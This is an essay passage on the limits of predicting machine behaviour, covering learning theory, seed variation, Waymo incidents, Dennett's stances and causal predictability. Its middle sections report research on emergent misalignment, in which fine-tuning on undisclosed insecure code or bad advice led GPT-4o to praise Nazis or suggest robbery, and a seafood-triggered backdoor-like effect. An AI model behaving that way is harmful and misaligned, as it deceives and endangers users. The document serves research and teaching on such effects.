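Marino and Tamburrini also cite a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant as showing that no machine can learn one simple kind of rule in this sense, but they overstate the result. The rule joins two lists of conditions with an "or", such as "throw it away if it is paper and crumpled, or plastic and empty". The formula requires only about 4,900 examples for such rules over 20 yes-or-no features. The hard part is finding, in a reasonable time, a rule that fits them. Pitt and Valiant showed that this is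 hard if the learner must give its answer as two lists, and if no fast method that uses random choices can solve NP-complete problems. Most experts believe the second condition, but nobody has proved it.

A learner can avoid the difficulty if it may give its answer in another form. The robot's rule is equivalent to four short conditions that must all hold: paper or plastic, paper or empty, crumpled or plastic, and crumpled or empty. With 20 features there are only 820 conditions with one or two parts. The learner can start with all 820 and cross out each one that fails for some object people threw away. The remaining conditions fit all the examples, and a computer can find them in an instant. However, the set of candidate rules is larger, and by the formula the learner needs about 57,000 examples.

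### The problem of induction

Marino and Tamburrini were mainly interested in who should pay for damage that a learning robot causes, but they began with what its makers can know. A buyer would like the manual to guarantee how the robot will behave under normal conditions. The makers know only that it did well on the training examples and on the test. To guarantee its behaviour, they must assume that those examples represent everything the robot will meet. Marino and Tamburrini argue that this assumption is as hard to justify as any inference from past to future, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction.

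Good test results don't remove the problem, because a machine can *overfit*, or match the quirks of its examples at the expense of other cases. In the extreme case, a robot memorises every labelled object and keeps everything else, so it makes no mistakes on the training objects but is useless on new ones. A test would expose that robot, but engineers can overfit a test as well. If a team builds a thousand versions and picks the one with the best score, that version may just happen to suit the test.

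People also rely on induction when they expect a bridge to stand or a switch to work. A learning machine differs in that the rule itself comes from examples. By contrast, the maker of an ordinary thermostat can work out from its written rule that it would turn on the heat at −40 °C, even if nobody has tested it at that temperature.

The avocado sorter complicates the argument, however. Once it has learned that t is 5, anyone can predict how it will classify an avocado of any softness, but it is uncertain whether the greengrocer would agree. Marino and Tamburrini's argument therefore limits forecasts that a machine will be *right* more than forecasts of what it will do. In a large network both kinds of forecast are difficult, because nobody can work out the rule from billions of weights, and engineers have to run experiments to find out what the machine does.

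### Equal scores, different behaviour

The salad shop's six avocados don't determine t. Any value above 4 and up to 6 classifies all of them correctly, but a machine with t at 4.5 and another with t at 5.5 disagree about an avocado with softness 5. The program above chooses t by taking the midpoint. In a neural network, the choice often depends on chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the *seed* determines both.

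For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alex D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same program and the same photographs, changing only the seed. All 50 scored 75.9 per cent on the standard test, give or take 0.11. Their scores differed far more on photographs that were blurred, pixelated or otherwise altered. D'Amour and Heller (2021) report in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that the spread on some of these tests was orders of magnitude wider.

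The researchers call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many machines that do equally well on the standard test but differ in ways that matter to users. They found similar differences in medical programs. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and its accuracy varied more from seed to seed with a new type of camera than on the standard test. Another recognised skin conditions, and the seed affected its accuracy for different skin types but had little effect on its overall accuracy.

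Newer systems still show the effect. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six training runs of a language model that learned to transcribe speech. All six started from the same weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which parts of the network the training switched off at each step. Their error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice.

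Larger models may be more repeatable in some respects. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how closely models trained with different seeds agreed on the probability of each next token. The models grew more alike early in training, then moved apart. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. Agreement was better on frequent words than on rare ones, so a forecast based on a model trained with another seed is probably least reliable for unusual text.

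Underspecification makes it risky to predict one machine's behaviour from the test results of another trained the same way. Engineers can partly avoid the problem by testing the copy that people will use, under the conditions it will meet. D'Amour and Heller recommend such stress tests, but engineers can only test for changes they anticipate, such as a new camera.

### Insecure code and praise for Nazis

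In the experiments on underspecification, the machines still did roughly the job they had learned. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a stranger change. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they took the already trained model and trained it further on a smaller set of data. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each with a reply in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it.

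The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis and at other times Gandhi and Martin Luther King. According to figures discussed in Evans's interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), the model gave malicious answers 6 per cent of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that brought out the effect most clearly. The original GPT-4o gave practically none in thousands of answers. The researchers called the change *emergent misalignment*, where a misaligned model is one that does not behave as its makers intended.

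They also ran controls to find the cause. Fine-tuning on nearly the same requests with secure code produced misaligned answers only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Evans explained in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the effect also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security. The model therefore seems to have learned from the deception as well as from the faulty code.

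The team found this by accident. They were testing whether models can describe their own habits, and noticed that the one trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. Before publishing, they surveyed AI and safety researchers without revealing the result, and the respondents did not predict it. Evans described the survey as small, and he knew of no earlier theory that implied the effect. The experts' intuitions failed, but a better forecasting method might have predicted the result.

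Other researchers have reproduced the effect with many kinds of data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for producing bad answers instead of giving it examples of them.

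The rates of misalignment vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of a 70-billion-weight model's answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found rates above 40 per cent in a much smaller model, with large differences between questions. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models became clearly misaligned, at 18 per cent, after fine-tuning on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat.

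Some of the lower rates may have little to do with malicious data. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on two sets of odd but harmless preferences. An earlier study found 4.01 per cent after training on malicious code. Any unusual fine-tuning may cause a few bad answers, but this can hardly explain rates of 40 per cent.

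Details of the data can mislead researchers as well. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in the length of the replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a measured rate of misalignment depends on who judges the answers and what threshold they use, and that two models with similar rates may misbehave in different ways. A forecast that a model will become "5 per cent misaligned" is therefore of little use in predicting what it will do.

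Mixing in good data can also leave the bad behaviour in place on topics that testers are unlikely to try. In an experiment that Evans described to 80,000 Hours, most of the training examples were ordinary recipes, but those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The resulting model behaved badly only when a question involved the sea. It suggested freelance work when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

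### Forecasting the effects of training data

Evans's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Before it became a chatbot, the model learned to continue all kinds of text from the internet, including the words of heroes, villains and trolls. Later training taught it to play a helpful assistant. An assistant that secretly sabotages code but is kind in every other way would be an odd character, so training may more easily make the assistant malicious in general. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation.

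Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to break down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million recurring patterns, or *features*, and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest control over misalignment. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found many stories about villains and domination.

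*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen, Evans and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to measure a trait. At each step, a network's activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers record this activity while the model gives evil answers and while it gives harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the evil average to get the vector. If the lists had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the vector would be (3, 0). Adding some of the vector to the model's activity makes its answers more evil, and subtracting some makes them less so. Evans compares the vector to a knob and warns that turning it too far produces gibberish. The vector also doesn't explain how the model represents evil.

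The vectors can also help predict the effects of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues compared the replies in a set of training data with the replies the model would have given by itself. If the training replies lay further along the evil vector, fine-tuning on them was likely to push the model in that direction. Designers can make this comparison before training. The toxic persona feature can provide a warning during training. Wang and colleagues found that its activity sometimes rose before their tests detected any misaligned answers. Further training on about 200 good examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

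Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of personas is misleading. In their view, the bad behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts and weakens as prompts become less similar. To test this, they collected 822 prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. They ran each prompt through the original model and measured how far the resulting activity was from the training data's average. Then they fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil.

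Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data. Over 12 combinations of models and data, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07. They also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

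Li and colleagues offer two arguments against the persona account. First, when they instructed a model to be evil, its answers showed no such fading with distance, so fine-tuning must do something different from switching to an evil character. Second, the pattern of activity linked to misalignment depended on the training data. When they took the pattern found after training on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, that model became *more* misaligned. These results count against the idea that every kind of bad data switches on a single evil persona, but they are compatible with Evans's looser suggestion that fine-tuning mixes traits from several characters and that the mixture shows most strongly near the training data.

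A forecaster can use their measure to judge which prompts are riskier, but not how often the model will misbehave. The figure of −0.73 also makes the measure look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer of the network that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. And the measure would not have helped the researchers in the 2025 survey unless they had first thought to ask whether bad code might affect answers on unrelated subjects, such as the choice of dinner guests.

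### Owls in the numbers

People could see that the insecure code was bad, but in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud, Evans and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data looks like nothing but numbers. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers, along with numbers associated with owls. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60 per cent of the time.

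The owl preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same original model, but not, for example, from a GPT model to one of Meta's Llama models. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers contain no hidden meaning. If some numbers suggested owls to any model trained on enough internet text, the Llama model should have picked up the preference too.

A made-up network with one weight, w, shows how such a transfer could work. Suppose its preference for owls is 3w, its tendency to write the digit 7 is 2w, and w starts at 1. Someone raises the teacher's w to 2 to increase its preference for owls from 3 to 6, which also increases its tendency to write 7 from 2 to 4. Training a student that starts with w at 1 to match the teacher's tendency to write 7 raises the student's w to 2, so its preference for owls also rises to 6. In another company's network, owls and sevens may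 depend on different weights, in which case learning to write more sevens would not affect the preference for owls. Real networks have billions of weights, and nobody has traced the connection in them in such detail.

The effect proved fragile in later experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method researchers usually use to fine-tune open models. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an addition of "rank" 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect weakened at very high ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

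The instruction at the start of a conversation mattered just as much. An unaltered Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. After fine-tuning on a wolf-lover's numbers at rank 32, with Qwen's usual opening instruction, the figure was 50.4 per cent. It fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers left that instruction out of the test. It reached 97.9 per cent at rank 8 when they used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing.

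Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, but that may be too strong. They could not check the original results with GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, which are small enough to train without LoRA.

Either way, someone who read every line of the training data could not have predicted the owls. They would also need to know which model generated the numbers, which model was trained on them, how the fine-tuning worked and what instruction came first. This matters because companies often train cheaper models on the output of better ones. Evans mentioned a case at Google DeepMind in which one Gemini model's habit of denying that the year was 2026 passed to another, even though the engineers had filtered out examples of it. The two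 models did not come from the same original model, so he suspects that the text contained subtle clues that the filter missed.

### Learning after release

Like most chatbots, all of these models had stopped learning before anyone asked them a question, so a tester can examine the same model that the public will use. If a machine keeps learning, test results apply only to the version tested. Later training may also make the machine lose an ability it had when it passed. Predicting what it will do next month requires predicting what it will experience until then.

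In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. The company had been encouraged by XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a vice-president at the company, apologised and wrote that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. However, some of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user typed, which required no learning.

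A more recent example is Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests the next change while a programmer types. In September 2025 the company said that it retrains Tab on the suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. Each version is frozen but may be in use for only a few hours, which leaves little time for the kind of review that regulators expect when makers of medical software seek advance approval for later changes.

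The objective still allows a useful forecast. Cursor explained its method with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A version that has learned well will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Someone who knows this can predict that Tab will make fewer suggestions if programmers become less likely to accept them, without knowing what code it will suggest.

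## Predicting a machine in an open environment

A machine that has stopped learning and has no random element can still be hard to predict if its actions affect what it senses next. The avocado sorter receives the same next avocado whatever it did with the last one, but when a robot vacuum cleaner turns left at the sofa, its next readings come from the left side of the room. Predicting the robot's inputs therefore requires predicting where it will go.

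Two rules take turns in this loop:

action = M(internal state, sensor reading)

next situation = W(present situation, action, outside events)

M is the machine's rule, and its makers may have a complete description of it. W is the way the world responds, which nobody can describe completely. The new situation produces a new sensor reading, and M applies again. A forecast ten steps ahead uses both rules ten times, and a mistake about either can affect every later step. If the vacuum cleaner crosses a hall 10 metres long and the forecaster has its heading wrong by one degree, the forecast is about 17 centimetres out by the far end. That is enough to get wrong whether the robot hits a chair leg. If it hits a leg it was forecast to miss, it backs off and turns, and the rest of the forecast no longer matches its path.

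On a chessboard, W is short enough to write down. An *open environment* is one whose contents and events nobody can list beforehand, such as a street or a living room.

The loop also makes it harder to rely on the guarantee for learning machines, which covers only situations like the training examples. A car might learn to steer from recordings of careful drivers, who keep to the middle of the lane. If a small error takes the car towards the edge, where the view is unlike most of the recordings, its next error may be larger. The car's own steering has caused a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a system's training or tests and those it meets in use.

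### An ant on a beach

The American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known illustration of how much a machine's environment contributes to its behaviour. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep ridge of sand at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines showing an unlabelled drawing of the path to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or a boat sailing upwind between shoals.

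An ant's path across a beach is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon argued that its complexity comes from the surface of the beach rather than from the ant. The ant knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. Another small creature with the same home might take much the same route. Simon suggested testing the idea by building a machine the size of an ant and giving it a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round anything it can't climb. If the machine behaved like the ant, the ant's cells and molecules, however complicated, would hardly matter for predicting its route.

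A forecaster who knows the ant's rules can therefore predict little about its route without a map of the beach, but can trace it pebble by pebble with one. Latour's remark that we need to know the particular mediator applies more to the beach than to the ant, because moving the pebbles changes the route a lot, while replacing the ant with a similar creature barely affects it.

Simon extended the hypothesis to human thinking, but he preferred to count the large store of information in a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. If we count a language model's learned weights in the same way, only the short program that uses them counts as the machine, and it looks simple too. A forecaster still has to know what the weights contain, so counting them as part of the environment doesn't make the model easier to predict.

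### Two sensors and two wheels

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of even simpler machines in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back. A wire connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that wheel turns.

Suppose each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading of the sensor connected to it, and the wheels are 10 centimetres apart. A lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 12 and the right one 8. The right wheel then runs at 12 and the left wheel at 8. The vehicle moves forward at 10 centimetres per second and turns left at about 23 degrees per second. After half a second it is closer to the lamp and faces it more directly. The readings might now be 12 and 11, so it turns more gently and travels faster. Both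 readings keep rising as it approaches, and it hits the lamp at speed.

If the wires run straight instead of crossing, the left wheel gets the value of 12 and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades behind it. Braitenberg remarked that an observer would call the vehicle with crossed wires aggressive and the other a coward, although they differ only in where two wires end.

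When a machine corrects its own errors, people can often predict where it will end up even if they can't predict how it gets there. The crossed vehicle's loop makes its exact path harder to predict, because the path depends on the lamp's position, the bumps in the floor and the grip of the wheels. But if a bump knocks the vehicle to the right, the left sensor gets more light and steers it back, so it will probably hit the lamp anyway. A thermostat's loop corrects the temperature of a room in the same way.

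Braitenberg drew another lesson from his vehicles, which he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, an introduction to a computer simulation of them, explains that it is much harder to guess a machine's internal structure from its behaviour than to create a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes his remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

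The inventor starts with one wiring and finds out what it does, but an observer has to work back from the behaviour, which many different mechanisms could have produced. A vehicle that rams a lamp might be following the lamp's light or heat, or might have stored its position on a map. The observer may never find out which just by watching, but she has a better chance if she can interfere. If she covers the left sensor of the crossed vehicle, its right wheel stops and it circles to the right, whereas a vehicle with a map would drive on to the lamp. If she substitutes a lamp that gives off hardly any heat, a heat-seeking vehicle will ignore it.

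The law is a generalisation from thought experiments, though Shalizi, who reviewed the book, points out that all the vehicles could be built and that engineers made some very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. The law doesn't mean that inventors can foresee what their inventions will do. In a later vehicle, the motor speeds up as the light grows stronger, up to a point, then slows down. Such a vehicle may approach a lamp, veer away and circle back. Braitenberg warned readers that they would struggle to imagine the variety of its behaviour, even though they knew exactly how it worked.

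### Waymo's cars in California

Alphabet's Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Yet *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

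A crash rate supports a statistical prediction about a whole fleet, but not an exact prediction of what any one car will do. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, those rates give about 182 crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,023 for human drivers.

The rate also doesn't directly measure crashes on freeways, because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small for a comparison and analysed only ordinary streets. On any road, entering a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, and the company said there were no injuries or collisions in the November construction zone.

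According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after several failed to recognise construction zones and closed ramps. The regulator noted that the November incidents came after the company had made corrections. By then, anyone could have predicted that a car might enter another closure, but not when or where. Waymo has since kept its driverless taxis off freeways everywhere, which prevents this failure without anyone having to predict it.

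An earlier crash illustrates the loop between sensing and acting. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes it from the company's recall filing. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction. One signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know that the car would not keep acting on the signal once it lost sight of the officer, which is a fact about M, and that other vehicles would block its view at that moment, which is a fact about W.

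Other evidence supports Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81 per cent, over about 50 million miles. Waymo had raised its figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its advantage would still be about 74 per cent.

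The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on the roads and the people as well as on the cars. In San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars at 0.67. In Phoenix the figures are 1.95 and 0.56. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 per cent lower in San Francisco and 71 per cent lower in Phoenix, a gap that exists mainly because the human rates differ so much. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average human driver includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk, and that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. A forecast for faster roads, or a comparison with more attentive drivers, would need different figures.

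Accident counts can also mislead when a fleet is growing. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the number per million miles fell, according to the L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The machines also change. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's current software and vehicles may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

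### Predicting a chess computer from its goal

People often predict a single act of a machine by asking what it is trying to achieve, without tracing its mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett analysed this method in "Intentional Systems" (1971), using a chess computer as his example. He distinguished three ways to predict its behaviour, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, a forecaster predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. For the chess computer, she would have to follow the current through every component, which is hopeless for finding its next move but useful if someone has unplugged it. From the *design stance*, she assumes that the machine works as its designers intended and predicts from the design. She could find the next move of Samuel's checkers program, for example, by following the program by hand, without knowing about the computer's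 circuits.

From the *intentional stance*, she treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. She works out the best move and predicts that the computer will make it. If the opponent leaves a queen where one of the computer's pawns can safely take it, she can be fairly sure that the pawn will take the queen. If the computer has thirty legal moves and four are about equally good, she can expect one of the four but can't say which. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so that an opponent's best hope was to assume they would play well.

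The design stance is weaker still when nobody wrote the machine's rules. The designers of a neural network did not assign a function to each weight, so they can't predict its behaviour by asking what each part is for. Someone who knows the training objective can expect behaviour that would have scored well in training, which is close to predicting from a goal. Researchers can also learn a little about what the parts do by examining a trained network, as they did when they found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

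A description in terms of beliefs can also capture a regularity that no line of the program contains. Dennett later recounted a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The habit came from many parts of the program working together, not from an explicit rule, but an opponent who knew about it could still prepare for an early queen.

Predicting from goals is especially useful in an open environment, because the same goal leads to different actions as circumstances change. Someone who knows that an ant is going home can predict that it will go around a pebble put in its way. A passenger who doesn't know how a driverless taxi plans routes can still expect it to take another street if one is closed.

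The method's drawback is that the forecaster assumes the machine is competent. She would predict that a Waymo car would stay out of a closed construction zone because its goal is to drive safely and legally, and in November she would have been wrong. The method is also little help in predicting how a machine will fail, or which of several equally good actions it will choose. If training gave the machine a slightly different goal from the one its makers intended, she will confidently predict the wrong action.

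### Does talk of goals only redescribe the past?

A sceptic may object that beliefs and goals only redescribe what a machine has already done. After the incident at the construction zone, we can say the car "believed" the lane was open, but if it had stopped, we would have said it believed the lane was closed. If we can adjust the beliefs and goals to fit any behaviour, we cannot use them to predict what the machine will do.

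Dennett considered a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. That description is useless because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move. Describing a chess computer as wanting to win, however, lets us make forecasts we couldn't otherwise make. After a dozen or so moves, most games reach a position the computer has never faced before, so a forecaster can't look up what it did last time. She can instead write down beforehand that the computer wants to win, and use that to predict its next move in a hundred new positions. With thirty legal moves in each position, random guesses would be right about three times. If the forecaster does much better, the description of the computer's goal has predictive value, whether or not the computer really wants anything.

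The objection is stronger when several sets of beliefs fit the past equally well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) begins with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description might help people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. But if food has always been scarce when it was cold, and never otherwise, a bear that responds to cold and a bear that responds to lack of food will have behaved identically every year. In a warm winter with little food, the first would stay awake and the second would hibernate. Their past behaviour is evidence about both bears, but it is not enough to predict what either would do in that winter.

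### Two models that fit the same record

Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated how much an observer can infer in cases like this. They assume that an AI system acts as if it used a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect relationships, to predict what each decision would lead to. It chooses the decision with the highest expected *utility*, a score for how good the outcome is. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it learned. The observer can't see the world model but knows the system's inputs, its decisions and the utility of the outcomes, and has seen enough of every possible decision to know its effects in that environment.

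A system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, which gives a bounding prediction. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, the observer must show that some alternative has a higher expected utility in every world model that fits the record.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, which also affects the disease, is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows two world models, A and B, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one.

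| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, treatment 0 / 1 | With the drug, model A, treatment 0 / 1 | With the drug, model B, treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

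Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, so they fit the same record. In both, treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of cases and treatment 0 in 40 per cent. With the drug, the success rates for treatments 1 and 0 are 80 and 20 per cent in model A, but 40 and 80 per cent in model B. A system that uses model A will therefore choose treatment 1, while one that uses model B will choose treatment 0. The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 before the drug, so the record contains no evidence about how they respond when their blood pressure is 1.

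The observer can still work out how far the system's preference might go in either direction. When blood pressure is the only thing that changes and the system has no other information about the patient, the smallest possible advantage of decision d over decision d* is

P(z and success, under d) − [P(z and success, under d*) + 1 − P(z)]

where z is the new fixed value, here a blood pressure of 1, and every probability comes from the old record. The formula assumes the worst for d among the patients about whom there is no evidence. In the example, 40 per cent of patients had a blood pressure of 1 anyway. Treatment 1 succeeded with all of them and treatment 0 with half. If treatment 1 fails with all the others and treatment 0 succeeds with all of them, the result is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither is above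 zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

A different record could make the same system predictable. If patients with a blood pressure of 1 made up 80 per cent of the total, and treatment 1 still succeeded with all of them and treatment 0 with half, the smallest advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2. Every model that fits the record would then favour treatment 1. With these success rates, the observer can make the prediction if more than two thirds of patients start with a blood pressure of 1.

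### What the theorem rules out

According to the theorem, the observer can rule out a decision if and only if a figure of this kind is above zero for some alternative. Otherwise, no method can rule the decision out from the same evidence, because two world models fit that evidence perfectly but have different best decisions. Data from a million more patients without the drug wouldn't help, but observations from several environments can, for instance if the system has also learned from a trial in which doctors set patients' blood pressure.

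People can predict less when they know that something will change but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that the causes of blood pressure will be different, its past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Knowing more about the new patients narrows the possibilities. In one case, the system learns mostly from young patients, 40 per cent of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and moves to older patients, 90 per cent of whom do. The advantage of treatment 1 is then at least −0.55, which is still not enough to predict the choice.

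Real systems satisfy the assumptions only approximately, which usually makes prediction harder. If the system's expectations may differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the original figures of −0.4 and −0.8 fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also pursue its own idea of health instead of the outcome that doctors measure. If the two agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases that doctors count as successes, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two are related, the record does not help with prediction, and both figures are −1, the lowest possible value.

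In the environment where it learned, a grounded system's best decision still follows from the record, so none of this shows that AI systems are generally unpredictable. The theorem limits what people can infer about new situations from old behaviour, but they can also create a new situation and observe what the system does. For example, doctors could present the system with invented patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it recommends. In an open environment, the difficulty is knowing which situations to try. The same difficulty arose with the 50 image classifiers, whose differences appeared only when someone thought of blurring the photographs.

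Researchers who know the machine's internals could predict some of its choices without such a test. Suppose they found that the medical system predicts that patients with a given blood pressure will respond the same way whether or not the drug caused it. Among patients who had that blood pressure without the drug, treatment 1 always succeeded and treatment 0 succeeded half the time. The system would therefore rate treatment 1 at 1 and treatment 0 at 0.5, and choose treatment 1. The researchers could predict this without knowing anything else about its world model. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version of this result, in which the system makes a similar assumption only among patients who share some further characteristic. This narrows the range of possible preferences but does not always determine the choice.

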